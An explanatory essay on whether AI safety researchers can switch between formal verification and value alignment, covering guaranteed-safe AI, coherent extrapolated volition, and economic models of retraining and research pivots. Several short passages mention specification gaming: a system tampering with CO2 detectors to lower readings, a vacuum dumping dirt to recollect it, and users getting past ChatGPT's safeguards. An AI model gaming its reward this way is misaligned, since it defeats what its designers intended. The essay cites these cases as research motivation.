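# How far research talent can move between formal methods and value alignment

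## Formal methods, value alignment and the question of limited research hours

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. Value alignment is work on making AI systems pursue what people value, including the question of what that is. Both belong to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Because research hours are limited, some people ask which of the two should come first. The answer depends partly on how much each kind of work matters, and partly on what the daily work in each field involves and whether someone who does one kind could do the other.

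### A proof about a small program

The official tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, explains the idea with a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number. A version of it fits in a few lines:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  if x < 0 { r := -x; } else { r := x; }
}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" is the specification, the precise statement of required behaviour against which the verifier checks the program. It requires the result to be zero or more. The part in braces is the program. From these, the verifier forms a logical question, whether any whole number x gives a negative result. If x is below zero, the result is −x, which is above zero. Otherwise the result is x, which is zero or more. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many whole numbers, so the property always holds, whereas a test covers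 only the numbers somebody thought to try. A programmer could also state the property in a comment, but, as the Dafny tutorial points out, nothing forces a colleague who later changes the code to update the comment.

If the program is replaced with a single instruction that always returns 0, the verifier still accepts it, because zero is not negative. The proof is correct even though the program is useless. Requiring the result to also equal either x or −x fixes this, because it leaves exactly one permissible answer for each input. But a person has to notice that this requirement is missing, since the verifier checks the program only against the written specification.

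The verifier finds the proof for this program by itself. For harder properties, people use a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle in which a person writes the proof and the machine checks every step. The method has been used on real systems such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked against a formal specification to guard against crashes and unsafe operations (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*).

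### Guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want assurances of this kind for AI. They object to present practice because testers can miss a serious fault. They note that OpenAI had its testers examine ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of release.

Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails. The absolute-value program needed no world model because its specification concerned only an input and an output. A requirement that nobody come to harm concerns outcomes, so verifying it requires a model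 of cause and effect.

Because the guarantee is "relative to the world model", it weakens as the model's errors accumulate, which the paper illustrates with a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the system takes a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, so a guarantee over many steps needs a very accurate model.

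Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification encodes "all things that humans might want, in all contexts". At level 3, people write specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to put in formal language. Some of the near-term applications the team proposes are similarly limited, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that provably admits nobody without the right credentials. Others are much more ambitious, such as a household robot that must clean rooms, fetch things and move about safely without harming humans. The robot's specification is written in English and still has to be translated into logic. The team also concedes that strong guarantees, even for fairly simple properties of software, currently require "highly specialised cognitive labour", though they hope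 that AI systems confined to mathematics and computer science can take over much of it.

### Value alignment and value extrapolation

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Value alignment includes first working out what people value, and nobody has a complete list. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of the literature to define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that has to balance the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups.

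Value extrapolation is the part of value alignment concerned with how to extend present human values to new situations, or to what people would want on reflection. Its best-known early statement is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The paper explains the idea through a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Anybody who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

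Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to all of humanity and to much more than missing facts. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we would wish to be, and had grown up further together. An AI would act on such wishes only where those of many people agree. Yudkowsky names several ways the extrapolation can go wrong. The result may be unpredictable ("spread"), self-contradictory ("muddle"), or so remote from Fred's present outlook that nobody could explain it to him ("distance"). If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. The essay does not supply the procedure that takes a description of Fred's mind and returns his volition, which Yudkowsky describes as "something complicated".

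This essay would be an odd one to cite in favour of doing extrapolation first. Yudkowsky ranked choosing a goal for a powerful AI midway between two technical problems in theoretical difficulty, and compared early arguments about that choice to planning the victory party before the revolution. He added, however, that one can fail just as easily on the last step as on the first. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, likewise describes CEV as a target only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI on complicated targets.

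The OECD's author page, *Stuart Armstrong*, describes him as a mathematician and philosopher and the originator of the value extrapolation approach. *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong (2023), describes a problem called model splintering, in which features and concepts shift as the world changes. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places cases on a continuum. At one end is a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other end, the whole set of categories used to describe the world has changed, and it may be quite unclear what to do. Goals splinter in the same way. For example, a system might earn reward when detectors show less carbon dioxide in the air. In ordinary conditions, a lower reading means less gas. If the system tampers with the detectors, a lower reading no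 longer means that, and its designers need some way to settle whether the goal was about the reading or the gas.

Full-stack alignment is a current research programme that aims to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", structured representations that separate values from addictions and passing tastes and record why people hold them. This structure should let a system apply values in unforeseen situations and help distinguish changes of mind that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

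Other recent work does not adopt CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires a solution to the whole extrapolation problem, and proposes instead a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, with room for plural values beyond it. An hour on "value extrapolation" could therefore now mean quite different work, such as moral theory about idealised agents or an experiment on how a learned concept behaves in unfamiliar data, and different people would be suited to each.

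### Where proofs depend on values

Russell and colleagues recognized early that formal methods and value alignment are connected. Their list of research priorities, published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, accompanied an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It includes both verification (did I build the system right?) and validity (did I build the right system?), and places the difficulty of aligning powerful systems with human values under validity.

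They write the typical result of a verification effort as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a valid proof can therefore still go wrong because φ is false. The absolute-value program is an everyday example. Its proof is about mathematical integers, which have no upper or lower limit. With fixed-size integers, such as Java's standard ones, the same code returns a negative result for the lowest integer, because the corresponding positive number does not fit.

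ψ may also be the wrong requirement. Suppose the goal of a robotic vacuum cleaner is to collect the largest possible amount of dirt. If it can empty its own container, it does best by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Russell and colleagues report that people who verify software often observe that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code, and add that there is no straightforward way to verify the specification itself. That would require a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with, and none exists.

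A second look is usually enough to check a specification for absolute values or dirty floors, but not one for human values. Russell and colleagues argue that even the law, which is already written down, would be a poor specification if taken literally, because legislators rely on human interpreters who share the background values. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" has contested borderline cases, and that the obvious measurable proxies, which usually accompany harm, may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for them. In one passage they suggest that a specification might define harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome, which is close to putting Yudkowsky's Fred inside a formal specification.

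In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research lists guaranteed-safe AI and the full-stack alignment group separately but identifies the same difficulty for both: value is fragile and hard to specify. It also says the guaranteed-safe approach requires solving the problem of ontology, meaning which categories a description of the world should use. This is the far end of Armstrong's continuum.

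Proofs vary, though, in how much they depend on a theory of value. The login check needs none. The DNA synthesiser needs a biologist to say which sequences are dangerous, and a philosopher would have little to add. The dependence grows as specifications approach level 7, so the most ambitious formal methods projects must wait for moral philosophy, but engineers could start on less ambitious ones now.

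Value alignment may in turn need formal work, because a well-chosen goal is of little use if the system loses it when it modifies itself. Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that preserving a well-specified goal through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory. Russell and colleagues were less sure, because Gödel's incompleteness results imply that a powerful formal system cannot be used in the obvious way to verify a very similar one without becoming inconsistent. They did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem.

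### Three occupations

A proof engineer usually has a degree in computer science or mathematics, often with a doctorate in logic, programming languages or verification. Proof engineers spend much of the week stating definitions and intermediate claims, trying to prove them, and working out why an attempt failed. The claim may be false, or true but too weak to support the next step, or the tool may need a hint. When somebody changes the code, old proofs break and need repair. On the first day of a formal-methods project, a proof engineer can start specifying a small component with a clear purpose. In value alignment, the same habits are useful for finding ambiguities and contradictions in a set of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, made up of formal rules ranked by priority, and a proof engineer could help write one immediately. The training does not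 cover how to rank the rules, such as whether avoiding a scratched car should ever outrank staying in lane.

Machine-learning engineers come from computer science, statistics, physics and similar subjects, and learn much of the craft on the job. They prepare data, write training and evaluation code, start runs that may take days, and try to find out why a model got worse. They judge results by scores and curves, rarely by proofs. They already do much of today's practical alignment work. Arb Research estimates the full-time-equivalent staff on iterative alignment, which adjusts a model's behaviour by training on its outputs, at more than 500 "in some sense". Machine-learning engineers can train a model on human preferences on their first day. In formal methods, they can build the learned parts, such as a model that searches for proofs or one that predicts the environment. They are less prepared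 to write long proofs in Isabelle or to work out what preference data is evidence of. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most such data does not single out one underlying set of preferences, however much of it there is.

The moral philosopher typically has a doctorate in philosophy and an academic post. The work is teaching, reading, and writing arguments that colleagues attack, often with an imagined case in which a principle gives the wrong answer, and it may involve no software. Yet a good deal of it carries over to value alignment immediately. Edelman and colleagues observe that nobody can ask people about every possible pair of options, so a researcher who wants to learn someone's values must choose which questions to ask, and needs some theory of what values are to choose well. To find out whether a person values integrity, the researcher might ask about a promise that person would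 now be better off breaking. In formal methods, a philosopher can read a proposed definition of harm and look for the case it gets wrong, much as somebody spotted the vacuum cleaner's loophole, but could not yet write the definition in logic or prove anything about it.

In all three occupations, people can probably criticise work in another field well before they can produce it. Russell and colleagues expected that even simplified rules for a self-driving car in an emergency would need both ethicists and computer scientists. The two groups can work together on such rules without either retraining in the other's field.

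### The question and the complaint

Competent researchers have limited hours before AI systems become far more powerful, which raises the question of whether they should work first on formal methods or on extrapolating human values. Put this way, it sounds as if the same hours could go equally well to either.

The complaint is that research hours are not interchangeable between people. An expert in Lean who spends an afternoon on moral theory does not produce what a moral philosopher would have, and the reverse is at least as true. If hardly anybody in either field would or could switch, then ranking the two fields redirects very few hours. Some people do contribute to both, such as Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the complaint depends on how rare such people are and how much everybody else would lose by moving.

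## What it means for research hours to be interchangeable

Banknotes are fungible because a lender who gets back a different ten-pound note loses nothing. Research hours are fungible to the degree that they keep their value when a person moves to another field. People who complain that research talent is not fungible may mean any of three things, each of which leads to different advice.

### Three ways for talent not to be fungible

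Take a proof engineer who has spent ten years working in Isabelle, and whose employer now asks her to work on value extrapolation.

Sometimes people mean that researchers in the same field differ in quality. Hiring managers talk this way when the best candidate for a post is far better than the next one. Suppose our engineer gets through twice as much proof work as a colleague. That is a good reason to pay her more, but not to keep her on proofs, because she may also be twice as good as most people at the new work. If so, her talent raises what she would achieve in both jobs by the same factor, so it doesn't favor either one.

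People may instead mean that researchers lose productivity when they change fields. Yudkowsky makes a harsh version of this claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He writes that you cannot "just pay $5 million apiece" to geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment work. He argues that they made their names in fields where anybody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, that they may do less well without that feedback, and that they probably don't know where the real difficulties lie.

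Our engineer fits this description fairly well. Isabelle checks each step of her proofs, but no program will check whether she has extrapolated somebody's values correctly. She would have to read a good deal of moral philosophy, find new colleagues, and learn what counts as progress in a field whose members disagree about it. Her eye for ambiguity would still be useful. It is hard to tell from Yudkowsky's passage how much ordinary, useful work she would do, because he gives no examples and his standard is great work. He also makes the modest concession that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties, have better odds than "a random bloke off the street".

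The remaining possibility is that the outputs of the two fields cannot replace each other. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. A proof engineer can write down either requirement and prove that a program meets it, but she can't learn from the proofs which one the user wanted. If the user tells her, she still has to prove that the program does it. So even if our engineer could retrain overnight and lose nothing, her old project might still badly need the proofs she would have written.

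These claims are independent. People may be unable to switch fields even when their output can be replaced. Hand typesetters could not easily become programmers, yet software replaced nearly everything they produced. Conversely, one doctor may be able to do either of two jobs in an operating theatre, but the patient needs both done. The complaint about Lean experts and moral philosophers is about how much is lost when researchers switch fields. Evidence that some researchers are much better than others does not support it, nor does evidence that AI safety needs both proofs and values.

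### The argument in premises

An agenda ranking orders research programmes by how much an extra hour of competent work on each is worth. The complaint against using one here goes roughly like this:

1. Ranking agendas for limited hours assumes that the hours can go to either.
2. Most of the hours belong to specialists who would do much worse elsewhere.
3. So the ranking does not settle what most present researchers should do.

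People do talk as premise 1 describes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that guaranteed-safe AI moves the problem around without solving it, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world. He adds, "I would rather you spend your time doing threat modelling directly". Threat modelling means working out how a system could do harm and which of those ways to guard against. His advice makes sense only if the listener's time can go to either activity. It probably can here, since anyone who writes safety specifications already does something similar. Asking the same listener to work out what humanity would want on reflection is a much bigger request.

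The best objection to premise 1 is that people often make rankings for the marginal hour, meaning the next one to become available, and that hour comes from someone who has not yet specialised. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says its list of pressing world problems identifies those where "an additional person" can have the greatest impact, given how society already allocates effort. A student choosing a doctoral topic is such a person, and she can still enter either field.

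Unlike researchers, money and computing power need no retraining to move between the two fields. A funder can pay for either kind of work, and the same processors can train a model that searches for proofs or one that predicts human preferences. Mentors' time is scarce, and only some of it can move between the fields. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of several years of posts and documents on hiring, describes a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior ones to mentor them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, adds that each senior researcher can take on only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money for more. A mentor who could supervise in both fields therefore has to choose between them. But mentors are also partly limited by their own training,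 since a senior proof engineer can do little for a doctoral student in moral philosophy.

This objection shows that premise 1 is false as a claim about every ranking. The conclusion still mostly holds, because it is about present researchers, and an argument about students and grants does not apply to them.

The word "most" in Premise 2 is a problem. Arb Research's staffing estimate for iterative alignment suggests that machine-learning engineers may well supply most of the hours in technical alignment work. These engineers can work on either agenda without leaving machine learning, so if they do supply most of the hours, then most hours can move between agendas after all.

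A defender of the premise can reply that these engineers bring the same skill, machine learning, to both agendas. More of it won't fill either gap if formal methods lacks people who can write long proofs, or value extrapolation lacks people who can do moral theory. That seems right, but it changes the premise into the narrower claim that the scarce skills are hard to move, even though many of the hours are not.

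A specialist also doesn't have to move all of her hours. Criticising work in another field is easier than producing it, so our proof engineer could spend Friday afternoons criticising a colleague's definition of harm and lose little. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for whole careers than for a few hours a week.

Even if both premises are true of our engineer, the conclusion does not follow if one agenda is so much more important that working on it makes up for a large loss of productivity. 80,000 Hours thinks that, all else equal, extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries. If values work were worth 100 times as much as formal work, our engineer should probably move even if she kept only a fiftieth of her productivity.

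Showing that such a gap exists between formal methods and value extrapolation would take a separate argument, because 80,000 Hours is comparing AI risk with schooling, while these are two approaches to the same danger. It also warns that a person may have 100 times the impact in work that fits them better, which could cancel even a gap of that size. So the conclusion holds against a ranking that gives only an order, such as "values first". If a ranking also gives the size of the difference, that difference has to be compared with what the individual would lose.

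### When a move pays

Five quantities are enough for a first comparison. Let v(formal) and v(values) be the value of an hour of competent work in each field. The transfer rate, t, is our engineer's productivity in the new field after retraining, as a fraction of her productivity in the old one. It doesn't account for how important the fields are. If she did the work of one typical proof engineer and would do half the work of a typical values researcher, t is 0.5. Retraining takes R years, and she has T years of work left, including retraining.

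If she stays, she contributes T years at v(formal). If she moves, she contributes nothing for R years and then works for T − R years, each worth t × v(values). Moving is better when t × (T − R) × v(values) is more than T × v(formal). Dividing both sides by T gives the rule:

t(1 − R/T) × v(values) > v(formal)

Suppose values work is worth three times as much as formal work, t is 0.5, and retraining takes two years. With ten years left, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2, so she should move. If a year of her present work counts as 1 unit, she would produce 12 units by moving and 10 by staying. With six years left, the two options produce the same amount. With four years left, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75, so she should stay, because she would produce 3 units by moving and 4 by staying.

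If her transfer rate were a third or less, she should stay no matter how long her career was. Three times a third is 1, so her work after moving would be worth at most as much as her work now, and she would also lose time to retraining.

For the limited-hours question, T covers only the years before AI systems become far more powerful, not all the years until she retires. If our engineer is 30 but expects her work to matter only for the next four years, her T is 4. This is a problem for anyone who wants to redirect specialists because time is short, since the shorter the time, the fewer of them can make up for the research time they lose to retraining.

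The rule is crude because it ignores any useful work she does while retraining, which would favor moving, and what her old team loses without her, which would count against it. It also values work done ten years from now as much as work done today, although early results may matter more. *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) uses a similar model for mathematicians who change fields, with a separate cost of moving for each person.

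It also assumes that she knows her transfer rate, which she almost certainly does not. Suppose she thinks t is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and that the first six months of retraining would show her which. The average is still 0.5, so with four years left an irreversible move yields 3 units on average, against 4 for staying. But she could retrain for six months and return to proofs if t turns out to be 0.2, which would yield 3.5 units. If t is 0.8, she finishes retraining and produces 4.8 units in the two years that remain. The average is 4.15, slightly better than never trying. This depends on her employer keeping the post open and on six months being enough to tell, which it may not be in a field without quick feedback.

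### When one field's output can stand in for the other's

So far v(formal) and v(values) have been fixed numbers. They cannot be if the worth of a proof depends on whether somebody has worked out what to prove. Economists handle this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different inputs into an amount of output. Let F be what formal methods produces, V what work on values produces, and Y their joint contribution to safety. A standard choice is:

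Y = (F^r + V^r)^(1/r)

Here r can be any number below 1 except 0. It determines the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily more from one field makes up for less from the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an ordinary elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. The elasticity of substitution instead describes how the best mix of inputs changes with their relative cost. If V becomes one per cent cheaper to produce relative to F, the best ratio of V to F rises by about s per cent.

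When r is close to 1, s is very large and Y is almost F + V, so a unit from either field adds about the same amount. When r is a large negative number, s is close to 0 and Y is close to the smaller of F and V, just as ten left shoes and three right shoes make three pairs. Whenever r is negative, Y is zero if either field produces nothing.

Suppose a funder has 100 researcher-years to allocate among newcomers, who lose nothing by going to either field. A year of formal work produces one unit of F, and a year of values work produces three units of V. At the best split, moving a year from one field to the other no longer raises Y. An extra year on formal methods adds to Y in proportion to F^(r−1), and an extra year on values adds in proportion to 3 × V^(r−1). These are equal when V/F = 3^s. Dividing V by 3 to convert units into years, the ratio of years on values to years on formal methods is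 3^(s−1).

| s | r | Best years on values | Best years on formal methods | Y if all 100 years go to values, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 99 | 1 | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 37 | 63 | 0% |
| almost 0 | very negative | 25 | 75 | 0% |

With s at 5, the fields are near-substitutes, and "values first" is excellent advice. The funder can ignore formal methods and lose less than one per cent of output. With s close to 0, each field is useless without the other, so a funder who put everything into values would get nothing. Most of the years should then go to formal methods, because a year of work there produces only a third as much as a year of values work. Making 75 units of V takes 25 years, while making the 75 units of F to match them takes 75.

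The same formula shows how quickly a ranking of the two fields by what the next hour is worth goes out of date. The next hour on values is worth 3 × (V/F)^(−1/s) times the next hour on formal methods. This ratio is 3 when the two outputs, V and F, are equal. If V grows to twice F, the ratio falls only to about 2.6 when s is 5, but it falls to 0.75 when s is 0.5, so the next hour is then worth more on formal methods.

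The ratio can also rise. If V is only half of F and s is 0.5, the next hour on values is worth 12 times the next hour on formal methods. The engineer with four years left, who should have stayed when the ratio was 3, should now move even though she would be only half as productive, because the rule gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3. "Talent is not fungible" can therefore support opposite advice. It is a reason for her to stay if it means that she would lose productivity, but if it means that the two outputs cannot replace each other, it may be a reason to send her wherever there is a shortage, even if she loses much of her productivity.

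### How replaceable the two fields' outputs are

Research on software suggests that specifications and proofs complement each other more than they substitute for each other. Lahiri calls specifications a prerequisite and says that "verification tools remain idle without them". An experiment in *SWE-Proof* (2026) supports him. AI agents tried to resolve reported issues in real software and resolved 85.0 per cent of them unaided. Requiring them to write their own specification and verify a solution against it before submitting did not help. When the researchers gave them a correct specification, they resolved between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent, depending on the verification tool. Part of the gain arose because the specification revealed which functions to look at, but agents given the specification still resolved 6.9 percentage points more on average than agents given only that hint.

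Something similar happens when proofs become easier to produce. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), language models suit proof-writing because a checker will reject any number of wrong proofs, a safeguard that specifications lack. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents built a large collection of verified security software, and the bottleneck moved from writing the software to specifying it correctly and reviewing it against the relevant standard. The production function predicts this when s is below 1, since the best use of people's effort then shifts towards one field as the other becomes more productive.

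But none of these specifications required a theory of human values. They described what software should do, which its users or maintainers already knew or could look up in a standard. The V in the production function stands for something much harder to get, and it is far from obvious that most formal work needs it.

The design that Dalrymple and colleagues propose needs a specification, and no amount of work on the verifier makes up for a missing one. A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out that the specification will often only say which states of the world a system may or may not enter, which is more cautious and easier than writing down all human preferences. It presents the approach as suited to electrical grids and supply chains, not as a way to build safe chatbots or to give a very advanced AI the right goals. A project to keep a grid within safe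 limits can succeed even if nobody makes progress on value extrapolation. For that project r is not negative, since F is worth something when V is zero. For a specification meant to cover everything people want, s may well be close to 0.

Formal techniques can sometimes do part of the specifier's job as well. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it did not require the result to include every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. An automated check against test cases found the gap. Somebody still had to supply the correct outputs for those tests, but that is a smaller job than writing a complete specification. So s is somewhat above 0 even here.

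A single value of s for the two fields would have to average over all these projects and would be very hard to estimate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated something easier, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and human labour in research at four AI companies. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In their baseline model the estimate was 2.58, which means that computing power and labour are good substitutes. In another model, they measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models. The estimate was then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that the two are almost perfect complements. They say it is not obvious which model is correct.

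Whitfill and Wu had wages and the rental price of processors to work with, but proofs and theories of value have no market price, and there is no agreed unit for counting either. Anyone who recommends a split between the two fields is therefore guessing at s, and in the table above the best share for values work ranges from 25 to 99 per cent depending on that guess alone.

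## What changing fields costs a researcher

The rule for moving needs a transfer rate and a retraining time, and nobody seems to have measured either for proof engineers who take up moral philosophy. Economists and other researchers have measured something similar for scientists in general, mathematicians and medical researchers. Their numbers are a better starting point than a guess, though it is unclear how well they apply to our proof engineer.

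### How far a paper lies from its author's earlier work

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, compared papers that stay close to their authors' earlier work with papers that lie far from it. They call a change of direction a pivot and measure its size by the journals a paper cites. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, an earlier version of the study, set out the formula. They count how often a new paper cites each journal, and do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years. The size of the pivot is then:

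1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the list of counts for the new paper and b is the list for the earlier ones. a · b is the sum, over all journals, of the two counts multiplied together. |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a, and |b| is the same for b. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

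Suppose our engineer's recent papers cited verification journal A 30 times and verification journal B 40 times. Her new paper, on how to define harm, cites journal A 3 times and an ethics journal 4 times. Then a · b is 3 × 30 = 90, |a| is 5 and |b| is 50, so the pivot is 1 − 90/250 = 0.64. That is slightly above the 2020 median, which was 0.60 excluding research on COVID-19. Most authors cite many journals, in proportions that vary from paper to paper, so even a paper on a familiar topic can score well above 0.

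Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5 per cent most cited papers from its field and year. They sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into 20 equal groups by pivot size. Hits made up 7.4 per cent of papers in the group with the smallest pivots and 2.2 per cent in the group with the largest.

To account for the possibility that people who make large pivots are simply weaker researchers, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with the same researcher's other papers. The smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits and the largest 1.8 points less likely. This gap of 3.9 points is smaller than the 5.2-point gap in the raw rates, so differences between people explain about a quarter of the raw gap. They explain more in a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had published repeatedly in the same journals. In that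 sample, comparing people only with themselves weakened the link between pivots and hits by about 45 per cent.

Other outcomes follow the same pattern. Papers with the smallest pivots receive about 30 per cent more citations than the average for their field and year, while papers with the largest pivots receive about 55 per cent fewer. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. The penalty grew over the five decades in 88 per cent of fields, so the average for the whole period may understate it for somebody who moves now.

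### Pushed by retractions, pulled by COVID-19

Comparing a researcher's papers from before and after she changes fields can still mislead. She may switch because her old work is going badly, and a bad period could weaken her papers on any topic.

Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, which give researchers who had been building on a retracted paper a reason to leave the topic, even if their own work was sound. They compared 18,505 researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction, but had not written it, with researchers who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected researchers' pivots grew by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. In the larger group of almost 165,000 people who had cited a retracted paper at least once,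 both changes were smaller, at 0.025 and 0.4 percentage points, as one would expect if moving causes the loss.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. If the pivots caused the whole fall in hits, a drop of 0.7 points for a shift of 0.037 implies a drop of about 19 points for a shift from 0 to 1. Few researchers have 19 points to lose, and the raw gap between the smallest and largest pivots is only 5.2. Perhaps people lose more when they are forced to move than when they choose the moment themselves. But a retraction may also do damage unrelated to moving, for instance if readers lose interest in the whole topic, including later papers on it.

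A smaller test in psychology makes explanations of this kind look quite likely. A well-known project tried to replicate 100 psychology studies and failed with 64. Among 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies, the size of their pivots grew by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. Such a small change of direction can hardly explain that drop. These tests are decent evidence that being pushed out of a topic harms a researcher's work, but poor evidence of how much harm the move itself does.

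The pandemic, by contrast, pulled researchers towards a topic. The median COVID-19 paper in 2020 had a pivot of 0.82. These papers had not had time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journals had become hits. Papers with larger pivots still did worse, but less consistently. Larger pivots went with worse results in 59.5 per cent of fields among COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5 per cent among other papers from 2020. Some of this difference is probably noise, because many fields produced few COVID-19 papers. Insiders may also have less of an advantage when a problem is new to everybody. If so, the penalty for entering a young specialism such as value extrapolation could be milder than for entering an old one such as normative ethics.

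### Reputation, collaborators and age

Researchers who change fields may face a penalty partly because readers in the new field don't know their names, even if their work is as good as before. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the readership is roughly constant. The penalty was 26 per cent smaller than when they compared that person's papers across journals. Reputation may therefore explain about a quarter of the penalty that remains after allowing for differences between people, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

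Papers with larger teams or new co-authors tended to be more successful, but the penalty for larger pivots held in large and small teams, and in teams with and without new members. This finding is hard to apply to collaboration between fields because the main comparison uses the average pivot of a paper's authors. Suppose our engineer, with a pivot of 1, joins four moral philosophers who each have a pivot of 0.4. The average is 0.52, which is below the 2020 median, so the paper would not count as a large pivot. The penalty mostly concerns papers whose authors have all moved far from their earlier work, and it is little guide to what one proof engineer can add to a team of philosophers.

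Being early in a career is not much protection either. Among researchers in their first three years of publishing, a shift from 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for those with at least ten years' experience. These estimates are too imprecise to show that newer researchers lose more, and a larger comparison between people found that the penalty increased slightly with age. Both analyses found a penalty for people near the start of their careers.

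The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, organised one evaluation of the study before *Nature* published it, according to Kao and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025). In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the anonymous reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method but wanted more on the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned measuring pivots by journals when fields were available.

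The published study reasonably answers some of these points. The penalty is similar whether the team counts citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when they measure pivots using 154 fields. The point about benefits is the hardest to answer with these data. A clumsy first paper in ethics may teach our engineer what she needs to write five good ones, but citations to the first paper would not show that benefit.

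### Mathematicians who changed fields

Borjas and Doran studied a case in which many researchers had reason to change fields at once. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them eventually settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had specialised differently from American ones. Differential equations, for example, made up almost 18 per cent of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5 per cent of American papers. American mathematicians therefore faced many new competitors in some fields and few in others.

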